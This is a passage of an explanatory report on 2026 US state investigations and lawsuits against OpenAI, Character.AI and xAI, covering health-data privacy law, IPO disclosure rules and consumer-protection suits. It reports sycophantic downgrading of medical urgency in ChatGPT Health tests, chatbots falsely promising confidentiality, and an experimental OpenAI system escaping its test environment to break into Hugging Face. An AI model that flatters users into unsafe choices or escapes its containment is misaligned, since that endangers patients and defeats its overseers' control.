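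Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called this loss of protection "dangerous" and warned that ChatGPT is "only bound by its own disclosures and promises", as quoted in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026). She is right about HIPAA but understates the protections that remain. The states can treat a broken promise as deception, and a company that quietly rewrites its terms for data it has already collected risks the same charge. The Federal Trade Commission can also bring such cases, and one of its rules requires many health apps to notify users when someone obtains their data without permission.

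### The state laws that do apply

Several states have gone further than general consumer protection law. The table simplifies their rules.

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (federal) | Health care providers, insurers, clearinghouses and companies working for them | Limits on using and disclosing patient data; security measures; notice of breaches | The federal health department and state attorneys general |
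| State consumer protection laws | Almost any business that sells to the public | No deceptive practices and, in many states, no unfair ones | State attorneys general and, in many states, consumers |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Businesses that handle the health data of people in Washington, with exceptions for data under HIPAA | Consent for any collection or sharing that the requested service doesn't need; signed permission for a sale; a right to deletion | Washington's attorney general and consumers |
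| California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | Providers, insurers and some businesses whose software stores medical information for patients | Permission for most disclosures of medical information | The attorney general, local prosecutors and patients |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data | Rights to see, correct and delete data, to stop its sale, and to limit some uses of sensitive data | The attorney general and the state privacy agency; consumers only after certain breaches |

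Washington's law could cause OpenAI the most trouble. OpenAI acknowledges in its health notice that data from its health features may fall under this law and a similar one in Nevada. But Washington defines health data by what it reveals about a person, not by the feature used to collect it, so a question typed into ordinary ChatGPT might also count. The state's attorney general could then argue that OpenAI doesn't need to train on the woman's question to answer it, and so should have obtained her consent first instead of only letting her opt out.

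OpenAI could reply that a question about antidepressants doesn't identify the asker's health, because people also ask on behalf of relatives or out of curiosity. That argument is weak when someone writes "my antidepressant". OpenAI could also say that it removes identifying details before training, but this defense depends on how well the removal works. No court is known to have decided whether the law applies to ordinary chatbot conversations.

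California's medical confidentiality law is more likely to cover medical records that users connect to ChatGPT than health questions they type. It covers some software designed to store medical information so that people can manage it, and OpenAI describes Health in ChatGPT in similar terms. But the information generally has to come from a provider or insurer, so the law probably wouldn't cover what a user types from memory. The state's general privacy law covers both, but its protections depend more on users knowing and exercising their rights.

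New York's legislature passed the New York Health Information Privacy Act in January 2025. The bill would have required companies to get specific permission for most uses of health information that weren't strictly necessary, but Governor Hochul vetoed it that December, the same month she signed the FAIR Business Practices Act. So although New York is leading the investigation, its health privacy law is weaker than Washington's, and it would probably have to show that OpenAI's handling of the data was deceptive, unfair or abusive.

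### Character.AI's chats go to auction

In November 2026, the states showed how they interpret a chatbot company's privacy promises. Character.AI, which has faced lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, had filed for bankruptcy in October and planned to sell its business along with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered by minors.

The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, was the first to raise concerns. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the office called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" and quoted one of the company's chatbots describing itself as "a safe, confidential space". The states later quoted a chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s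 December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect users. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a press release from Oregon's attorney general, identifies the ombudsman as Lucy Thompson.

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general filed an objection, which the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) summarizes. They argued that:

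- the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy, honor requests to delete data, or tell anyone if it passed the data on;
- Character.AI had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration";
- federal law forbids sharing the data of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission;
- bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court and the states had not.

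They were also suspicious of the opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI chose it. They asked the judge to reject it as opening bidder and to deny it a $350,000 fee if someone else won. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

The judge let the company open the bidding anyway, but only after Character.AI agreed to name its backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

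Smirks and Pangs won the auction after raising its offer from $10 million to more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of this was cash. Character.AI said the buyer would keep the service running, so adults' data would move with the platform and they could still open their old chats. Under-18 users' accounts and data would not go to the buyer.

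The states therefore got part of what they wanted, at least in principle. But if Character.AI relies on the ages people registered with, the chats of teenagers who posed as adults will go to the buyer. Adults' conversations with supposed therapists will go too. The company's announcement mentions the buyer's commitment to "high safety and privacy standards", but not whether the buyer must keep the old privacy promises. As of 5 December, the sale still needed court approval, and the court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

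The 42 objectors came from the District of Columbia and 41 states, including New York and Colorado. They are not the same 42 who signed the December 2025 letter. Massachusetts, for example, signed only the letter.

OpenAI's documents contain a similar tension. The company says in its health notice that it does not sell users' personal data, but the notice also permits disclosure in a business transaction, and the general policy lets it transfer data to a successor in a bankruptcy. OpenAI shows no sign of heading for bankruptcy, and its wording is clearer than Character.AI's seems to have been. A more immediate lesson for investigators is to ask ChatGPT whether its conversations are private. If it has given users the false answer that nobody else can read them, a careful privacy policy may not fully protect the company.

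### How good the medical advice is

ChatGPT could protect a user's data perfectly and still give her dangerous advice about her antidepressant. States suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT has given such advice, so independent tests matter to them.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested the January version of ChatGPT Health on 60 cases written by doctors. They varied details such as the patient's race and what relatives thought of the symptoms, which produced 960 answers. In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the doctors considered right. It recognized a stroke and a severe allergic reaction, but advised some patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

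In borderline cases, ChatGPT was also much more likely to change its advice, usually toward less urgent care, when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. This looks a lot like sycophancy, and it could physically harm patients. ChatGPT's crisis messages were unreliable, and appeared more often when a suicidal patient described no specific method than when the patient described one.

The 52% doesn't apply to health questions in general, because most aren't emergencies and the researchers chose cases that would expose weaknesses. A patient, unlike a written case, can also answer follow-up questions.

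Real conversations may not go better, though. An Oxford-led team, also writing in *Nature Medicine* in February, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do. Some used one of three AI models, including GPT-4o, and others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the other group. Some of the people using models left out important symptoms, and some didn't pick the right answer when the model offered it.

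A good score on a well-described case doesn't show that a worried person who describes it badly will get safe advice, which is a problem for how OpenAI supports its claims. The company says that hundreds of physicians help design its health tests, that doctors extensively tried Health in ChatGPT before release, and that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks. The models may well have improved a lot, and both *Nature Medicine* studies tested versions that OpenAI has since replaced.

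The states could ask OpenAI whether it reran the Mount Sinai cases on later models, and whether it tested those models with ordinary people as well as doctors. If OpenAI found that the emergency failures persisted and still promoted ChatGPT for health questions, the states would have much stronger evidence than an old test score.

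## Telling investors about the investigation

OpenAI must tell investors about its legal problems before it can sell shares to the public, although it can answer New York's subpoena in private. When the subpoena arrived, the company had already sent federal regulators a draft S-1, the registration statement for a US share offering. The main part of an S-1 is the prospectus, which investors read. OpenAI has since postponed the offering to 2027 and has not published the S-1, so nobody outside the process knows how the company will describe the investigation.

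### When OpenAI filed

Press accounts put the subpoena anywhere from two days to about a week after the filing, and they differ partly because OpenAI never gave the filing date. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), posted on 8 June, OpenAI wrote only that it had "recently submitted" the document, and added, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." Anthropic (2026), by contrast, announced its own draft on 1 June, the day it submitted it.

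Many reporters treated the date OpenAI announced its filing as the date it filed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) gives the filing date as Monday 8 June, four days before New York served the subpoena. The Next Web counted five days from that date until the investigation became public, although the news broke on the evening of the fourth day. StorageNewsletter, a trade site, dates the filing to "on or around May 22", three weeks before the subpoena, but cites no visible source.

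OpenAI can't have filed just two days before the subpoena, because the announcement came four days before it. It could have filed a week or three weeks before, but it is only known to have filed by 8 June. The exact date matters mainly for judging the first draft. A draft submitted in May would have been too early to mention Florida's lawsuit of 1 June or the subpoena.

### Whether the states chose the moment

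No evidence has emerged that New York chose the date of its subpoena because of the share offering, though The Next Web called the timing "difficult to ignore". A state can gain from serving a subpoena shortly before an offering, because the company will want to resolve the matter before investors start asking about it.

A message between the states' lawyers about OpenAI's filing would be good evidence that the subpoena was connected to it, as would a sign that New York had finished the subpoena earlier and held it back. A request about the offering would also suggest a connection, but the reported subjects don't include investors or finances.

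Four days is also very little time to form a coalition and agree on a demand covering nine subjects, so the states had probably decided to investigate before OpenAI's announcement. They could still have chosen when to send the demand, and they could have expected the offering, since Reuters' *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025) had reported the previous October that OpenAI might file as soon as the second half of 2026.

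Coincidence is just as plausible, because several events involving AI companies happened in June. Florida sued OpenAI on the day Anthropic announced its draft. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the Grok chatbot, listed its shares on the day New York served OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). There is no reason to think anyone planned either pair of events.

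### What happens while the draft is confidential

A company that files confidentially sends its draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. SEC staff comment on the draft and the company revises it, usually several times. Normally only the staff, the company, and its lawyers, auditors and banks see the draft. The staff check whether the company has told investors enough. They don't decide whether the shares are a good investment or whether accusations against the company are true.

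Under the SEC's long-standing policy, the company must publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, when it presents the offering to investors. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), SpaceX's prospectus became public on 20 May. Its shares were listed 23 days later. If OpenAI goes ahead with its offering, readers will be able to compare the draft it wrote before the subpoena with the later ones. The SEC also publishes its correspondence with the company some weeks after the review ends, so any complaint from the staff that OpenAI had played down the investigation should eventually become public.

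OpenAI had good reason to expect a leak. In April, almost four weeks before SpaceX published its S-1, Reuters quoted the document's warnings about Grok in a story that The Star republished as *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

Until the S-1 is public, a company can't offer its shares to ordinary investors, and careless publicity can count as an illegal offer. So OpenAI's June announcement cites Rule 135, which permits a short notice with little more than the company's name, the type of security and the rough timing. A company can still answer reporters' questions about its business, so OpenAI was free to confirm the subpoena. Assuring people that the investigation wouldn't affect the value of its shares would have been a bigger legal risk.

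The company may also meet large professional investors privately to gauge their interest. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, was holding such meetings before his company's prospectus was public. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026), which also cites CNBC, reports that OpenAI had not yet held any as of late June.

But OpenAI has been raising money privately, and private investors don't get an SEC-reviewed prospectus. They can ask about the subpoena during negotiations, and some may know more about it than the public. The law forbids OpenAI to lie to them or mislead them with half-truths. It protects them less if OpenAI says nothing, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission.

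### What a prospectus must say about a subpoena

The Next Web wrote that OpenAI will have to disclose the investigation in its prospectus. In practice it very likely will, but the rules don't automatically require it. The relevant rules are Items 103 and 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure requirements, and the accounting standard ASC 450.

Item 103 requires a company to describe any material legal proceeding that is pending or that it knows a government authority is contemplating. Florida's lawsuit is pending, so the prospectus must describe it under this item if it is material. Item 103 may not cover the subpoena, because federal judges in New York have held that an investigation isn't a pending proceeding unless the authority has at least indicated that it is considering a case.

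A shareholder could reply, though weakly, that New York probably relied on section 349, which refers to a "proposed action". That phrase is in the statute whether or not the attorney general has decided to sue. A letter warning OpenAI that the states planned to sue would be much stronger evidence.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The likely penalties alone might not meet that test. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million on Meta, which is about 0.04% of the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI that CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in June. Item 103 also lets a company leave out a case that is mainly about damages if the amount is no more than 10% of its current assets, or $8 billion for a company with $80 billion in current assets.

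But states usually also ask for a court order that changes how the company operates. An order restricting how OpenAI brings users back to ChatGPT, or which ads it may show them, could cost the company more than any penalty. This is the best argument that the investigation is material.

The subpoena is most likely to appear under Item 105, which requires a company to explain what makes its shares risky. The federal appeals court that covers California has ruled, in cases against Google's parent company and Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. OpenAI would therefore be unwise to write that regulators "may" investigate it. It could instead say that it received a subpoena from New York in June 2026, name the subjects, and add that it can't predict the outcome. Newspapers have already printed most of those facts, so disclosing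 them would do it little harm.

ASC 450 governs what goes into the accounts. A company records a loss when the loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in the notes to the accounts. As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI thought it would probably have to pay between $50 million and $300 million, with no amount in that range more likely than another. It would record $50 million and disclose that the total could be $250 million higher.

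None of that applies to a subpoena with no stated claim unless OpenAI thinks the states will probably make one. Otherwise, it doesn't have to mention the matter in its accounts. In June, it could fairly have said that it didn't know whether they would. That became harder to say in October, when eight more states sued the company, although none is known to have sued on the coalition's behalf.

The answers will change as the investigation develops:

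| Stage | Legal proceedings (Item 103) | Risk factors (Item 105) | Accounts (ASC 450) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena with no stated claim | Probably not required | Required if material | Nothing recorded; a note only if a claim is probable and a loss reasonably possible |
| States tell OpenAI they plan to sue | Required if material | Updated to mention the threat | A note if a loss is reasonably possible |
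| States sue | Required if material | Updated with the claims and the orders sought | A note, or a recorded loss if it is probable and OpenAI can estimate it |
| OpenAI offers to settle | As above | Updated if the terms would affect the business | Normally at least the amount offered |

OpenAI's lawyers have a strong reason to disclose too much rather than too little. If an S-1 contains a material error or leaves out something the rules require, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. New York's attorney general could also sue over misleading statements to investors under the Martin Act, the state's securities law, without proving intent.

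The prospectus could also help the consumer investigation. OpenAI will have to tell investors how it makes money and what could reduce its growth. If it writes that its revenue depends on people returning to ChatGPT every day, the states will compare that with its public statements about "healthy engagement". If it warned investors that age prediction often fails, the states would ask why it gave parents a more reassuring account.

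### How SpaceX and Anthropic described their risks

The closest comparison is SpaceX, which inherited several investigations when it acquired xAI, the company behind Grok, in February 2026. They concern claims that people used Grok to make explicit images without consent, including sexualized images of children. The Jerusalem Post lists inquiries in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California, among other places.

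SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, has a two-sentence legal proceedings section that refers readers to the notes to the accounts and warns that litigation is uncertain. In a risk factor about harmful output from Grok, the company wrote that it had been subject to investigations in the past and "may in the future be" again. This passage doesn't name any authority, and an investor who read only this passage couldn't tell whether an investigation was open.

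SpaceX was more direct elsewhere in its filing. According to PC Gamer, it disclosed that the allegations about sexualized images of minors were the subject of "investigations and inquiries from regulators and law enforcement authorities" in the United States and abroad. In the version The Star quoted, SpaceX also warned that such inquiries could lead to it losing access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past".

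That wording covers California's attorney general without naming him. It avoids presenting an existing investigation as a possibility, but investors learn little from it about who is asking questions or what they want to know. OpenAI could try similar wording, but it would look evasive because the subpoena is a single, widely reported event with a known date and list of subjects.

Four days after SpaceX listed its shares, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC that the filing left out the departure of xAI's co-founders. In August, SpaceX's first quarterly report as a public company showed $354 million set aside for litigation losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable", according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). That wording comes from the ASC 450 test. Because the figure is a combined total,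 it doesn't show what, if anything, SpaceX expected to pay over Grok. A company can therefore report its accruals this way without showing one opponent how much it is prepared to pay.

Anthropic, which has also gone public, is a less useful guide. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic's prospectus was expected to name public hostility toward AI and data centers as a key risk. Describing that industry-wide risk is quite different from describing a legal demand addressed to one company.

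### How the offering slipped to 2027

OpenAI was considering a 2027 listing before the subpoena. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had told associates she was aiming for 2027, although some advisers expected it in late 2026. The company was then discussing a valuation of up to $1 trillion and hoped to raise at least $60 billion. In its June announcement, it said that the listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company".

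Friar's date looked more likely by the end of June. On June 25, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward going public in 2027 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). According to PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, advisers reportedly gave management a choice between listing in 2026 at less than $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 to try for the full amount. Sam Altman reportedly refused to lower the target. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13% on the news, according to Dina.

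No known report gives the investigation as a reason for the delay, although the New York Times report appeared 13 days after the subpoena. According to Ma, a top consideration was SpaceX's listing, after which the shares rose and then quickly fell. Markets were unsettled, and investors who had just lost money on one huge technology offering might have been wary of another.

Altman gave a different explanation in September. "Given everything happening with safety," he told Fortune, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Asked about the date, he replied, "I would say not 2026." AI agents had recently broken into websites, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned, accusing his employer and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Altman said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that weren't obviously good for its shareholders. Public shareholders could make that harder, especially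 if safety work required the company to pause its most profitable research.

His explanation is plausible, but it also suited him, because a chief executive would rather say he is waiting for safety reasons than say investors won't pay his price. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepted that the safety fears were valid but wondered whether it was easier to talk about a frightening future than about present concerns.

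OpenAI's difficulty raising money became more visible in the autumn. On 31 October, Dina (2026) cited the Financial Times in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reporting that some investors had reduced their commitments to the company's private funding round during a sell-off in AI shares. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), in September OpenAI had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by 1 December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and expected to list in the first half of 2027. A day later, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that it was still struggling to complete the round.

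Even the lower valuation is 47% above March's $852 billion, so the subpoena and the state lawsuits haven't stopped OpenAI from asking for a much higher price. It isn't clear whether investors will pay it. The reported doubts are about the valuation, not the states, but investors who worry about a company's legal problems may offer less without explaining why. The banks' advice to OpenAI, or an account from an investor who pulled out, would be better evidence of whether the investigation played any part.

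The delay will probably give OpenAI more to disclose. A prospectus published in 2027 will have to cover whatever has happened by then in the investigation and the state lawsuits. If OpenAI settled with the coalition first, it could give investors the terms instead of an open-ended warning. The company therefore has a reason to negotiate before it lists, and its hurry may encourage the states to ask for more.

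## Suing while the investigation runs: state cases against OpenAI and other chatbot makers

By early December 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI without waiting for New York's coalition to finish its investigation. Florida sued in June, eight states on the same day in October, and California in November. None of them is known to have used documents that OpenAI produced under the June subpoena. They relied largely on the company's own statements, news reports, published research, and lawsuits by users and their families.

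### Why a state might not wait

A state can sue long before it has enough evidence to win. If OpenAI asks the judge to dismiss the case early on, the judge generally assumes that the state's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. If the case proceeds, the state can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, and the judge can enforce the deadlines. The state may therefore end up with much the same evidence as the coalition. It also chooses the court and doesn't have to agree on its claims with dozens of other attorneys general.

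Public evidence is usually weakest on what the company knew, so a state that waits to sue can read the staff's internal messages first and drop any claims they don't support. Losing an early suit can also hurt other states' cases. If a Florida judge ruled that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, the ruling wouldn't bind a court in New York, but OpenAI would cite it there.

States can't delay suing indefinitely, because their laws set deadlines. Lawyers often solve this with a tolling agreement, in which the company agrees to pause those deadlines while the investigation continues. OpenAI would have a reason to sign one, since the states might otherwise sue immediately, but no such agreement with the coalition is public.

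### Character.AI and Grok

Kentucky was the first state to sue a company over companion chatbots. In January 2026 its attorney general, Russell Coleman, accused Character.AI of presenting its service as harmless entertainment while its characters exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. He relied on Kentucky's consumer protection law and a data privacy law that took effect that month.

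Coleman could write his complaint without a long investigation because families had been suing Character.AI since 2024 and had already published many of the chatbot conversations. Two months before he sued, the company barred minors from open-ended chats, which made a court order less urgent, but it could still face penalties for the earlier period.

Character.AI's bankruptcy in October showed a danger of waiting to sue. A bankruptcy filing stops most lawsuits against a company, but a state can usually continue a case that enforces its consumer protection laws. It can get a court order and have the judge set a penalty, but it has to seek payment alongside the other creditors. OpenAI is far richer, so this risk matters less to the coalition than it did to Kentucky.

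California moved even faster over the sexualized images people were making with Grok. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation on 14 January and demanded two days later that xAI stop. He could act quickly because anyone could see the images. It is much harder for an outsider to document flattery in private conversations, or why it happens.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

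Florida's investigation of OpenAI was public by 16 April, when The State AG Report's *MT Steers Auto Data Inquiry* (2026) listed it. On 1 June, Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally in a state court in Highlands County. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that he wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, a court order to change OpenAI's conduct, and disgorgement (giving up money made by breaking the law).

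The suit contains ten counts, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The table shows, in simplified form, what Florida would have to prove for each kind of count.

| Claim | Counts | What Florida has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and unfair practices | 4 | OpenAI misled consumers or treated them unfairly |
| Negligence | 2 | OpenAI owed people a duty of care, was careless, and injured someone as a result |
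| Product liability | 2 | ChatGPT is a product with a dangerous defect or inadequate warnings, which injured someone |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | 1 | OpenAI knowingly made a false statement for people to rely on, and someone relied on it and suffered |
| Public nuisance | 1 | OpenAI unreasonably interfered with a right the whole public shares, such as safety |

The Next Web considers the product liability counts the most important. If a court treated ChatGPT as a product, injured users elsewhere could cite the decision in their own cases, and under strict product liability they wouldn't always have to prove that OpenAI was careless. But these counts are harder for Florida to prove than the deception counts, because the state must connect a defect to an actual injury.

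Much of Florida's evidence comes from other people's accusations. The state alleges that ChatGPT helped a student prepare a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people, and its main source for the student's conversations with the chatbot is a complaint by a victim's widow. It also cites the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager whose parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT told him he could safely combine the supplement kratom with an anti-anxiety drug. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else on "information and belief". This is a normal way to start a lawsuit, but Florida will eventually need the conversations themselves.

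Several of the studies in the complaint cover chatbots in general. In one, 23% of teenagers who use them had felt manipulated or pressured, which is little evidence of how ChatGPT compares with its rivals. Florida also overstates at least one point when it claims that the free version of ChatGPT has no gatekeeping or age verification "whatsoever", since OpenAI had begun estimating users' ages in January. Florida could fairly have said that an estimate isn't verification and that it often fails.

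In announcing the suit, the Florida Attorney General said that OpenAI and Altman "ignored internal and external safety warnings". This accusation needs support from internal records more than any of the others. It also bears on civil penalties, which Florida imposes for deceptive practices only if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

The claims against Altman face obstacles of their own. A chief executive isn't liable for everything his company does, so Florida alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. He also lives in California, and Florida courts generally won't hear a case against an executive solely for work he did elsewhere for his company. They make an exception for fraud and other intentional wrongdoing, which gives Florida a strong reason to accuse Altman of deliberate deception, because a claim of carelessness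 might not be enough to keep him in the case.

Florida also opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI in the spring over the university shooting. A prosecutor would have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and no American court is known to have convicted a company over a chatbot's answers. The inquiry could still slow the civil case. OpenAI's employees can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, so a judge may postpone their testimony until prosecutors finish. The company has no such right and would have to hand over documents.

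In the complaint, Florida expressly gave up any claim under federal law, probably to make it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. As of mid-October the suit was still pending in state court, and no ruling on its claims is known.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI system escaped its test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident gave the states a new subject, which New York could hardly have anticipated when it issued its subpoena a month earlier.

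Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, responded on 3 August with a letter to Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve evidence, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop testing its models' ability to carry out complex attacks until it could show that the testing was safe. They based these demands on "facts already in the public record", mainly news reports and the two companies' own accounts of the break-in. Such a letter can't force OpenAI to stop anything, but if the company later loses relevant documents, a judge will know that it had been warned.

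All fifteen were Republicans, according to The State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement of the letter lists Alaska as a signatory, but the signed copy instead has Arkansas, which sued OpenAI two months later.

Alabama then sent its own subpoena about the break-in. Its attorney general's office presented the subpoena as a way to protect consumers while "striking the appropriate balance to foster innovation". Alabama isn't known to have sued OpenAI since.

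### The eight suits of 14 October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. They had clearly prepared together. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they used the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents especially, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They say ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and failed to discourage suicide or violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. As in the December 2025 letter, they connect sycophancy with engagement, arguing that flattery and imitated emotion made people dependent on ChatGPT.

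According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states say OpenAI put up a false front of safety that included its nonprofit origins, its app's age ratings, and a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. The pledge may be the easiest to check, since OpenAI must have records of how it used its computers. A broken promise isn't necessarily deceptive, so the states would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI never intended to keep the pledge, or that it went on advertising it after giving up on it.

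The states are suing under different laws. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird sued under the state's consumer fraud law, alleging that OpenAI failed to warn users properly or to restrict what minors could do. Her petition draws on lawsuits by parents whose children died, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). A separate count in the petition concerns OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Montana added claims under its privacy law.

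Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, sued OpenAI under the state's general consumer protection law, its deceptive trade practices law and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The design code act regulates how companies design online services for children, so Hilgers may be able to argue that ChatGPT's design is itself unlawful, even if a judge finds that OpenAI's advertising was accurate. But a law on how a service may interact with children is more open to a free speech challenge than a ban on false advertising.

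The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). A judge could fairly easily order OpenAI to check users' ages or display a warning, since an outsider can test whether it has obeyed. An order on Iowa's count about agents would be harder to write, because the judge would have to decide how OpenAI may test systems that few people outside the company understand, and someone would have to monitor the results.

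When Bird announced her suit, she quoted Altman, who had recently told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. She said the attorneys general refused to accept that. The quotation is effective politically but less useful in court, because a chief executive who says publicly that his technology will do some harm isn't hiding the risk. OpenAI's messages to parents, however, were much more reassuring.

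### Whether the October states belong to the coalition

Iowa was preparing its case before New York sent the subpoena. On 29 April 2026, its chief deputy attorney general asked the state's Executive Council for permission to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. He explained in the Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026) that the claims were novel, that no court had yet fully decided such a case, and that the work would need "extensive resources". The firm would be paid only out of what Iowa recovered.

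This request came six weeks before the June subpoena and more than five months before the October suits. If Kibler Fowler & Cave is the firm that the eight states share, the suits probably grew out of Iowa's project rather than New York's. Bernard and Hendrix describe the shared counsel without identifying the lawyers, so the connection is likely but not certain.

The October states also have more in common with the group that sent the August letter about Hugging Face than with the larger group that wrote about sycophancy in December 2025.

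| State that sued in October | Signed the December 2025 letter | Signed the August 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | No | No |
| Arkansas | Yes | Yes |
| Idaho | Yes | Yes |
| Iowa | Yes | Yes |
| Kansas | No | Yes |
| Montana | Yes | Yes |
| Nebraska | No | Yes |
| West Virginia | Yes | No |

Thirty-eight of the 50 states signed the December letter, so eight states picked at random would include about six signers. These eight include five. Only 15 states signed the August letter, so a random eight would include two or three signers, but the October group includes six. Party probably explains much of this, because every October state except Arizona has a Republican attorney general. New York and Colorado have Democratic ones.

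Some of the eight could still belong to the coalition. Iowa, for example, could have joined New York's investigation while preparing a separate case. The contents of the suits don't settle the question, because a member that had read OpenAI's documents would probably have promised to keep them confidential, and so might leave them out of a public complaint.

States that quote a company's confidential documents in a lawsuit usually file a version with passages blacked out and argue later about what the public may see. No known report describes the October complaints as redacted. The facts that Opsahl, Bernard and Hendrix report from them could all have come from public sources, including whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions about its agents. The eight states therefore probably didn't use documents from the June subpoena. If their cases survive, they will get documents of their own, and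 courts in Des Moines or Phoenix may then release evidence that New York had promised to keep private.

### California sues over OpenAI's agents

On 30 September, Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI about the break-in, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* described the subpoena as part of a broader investigation into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

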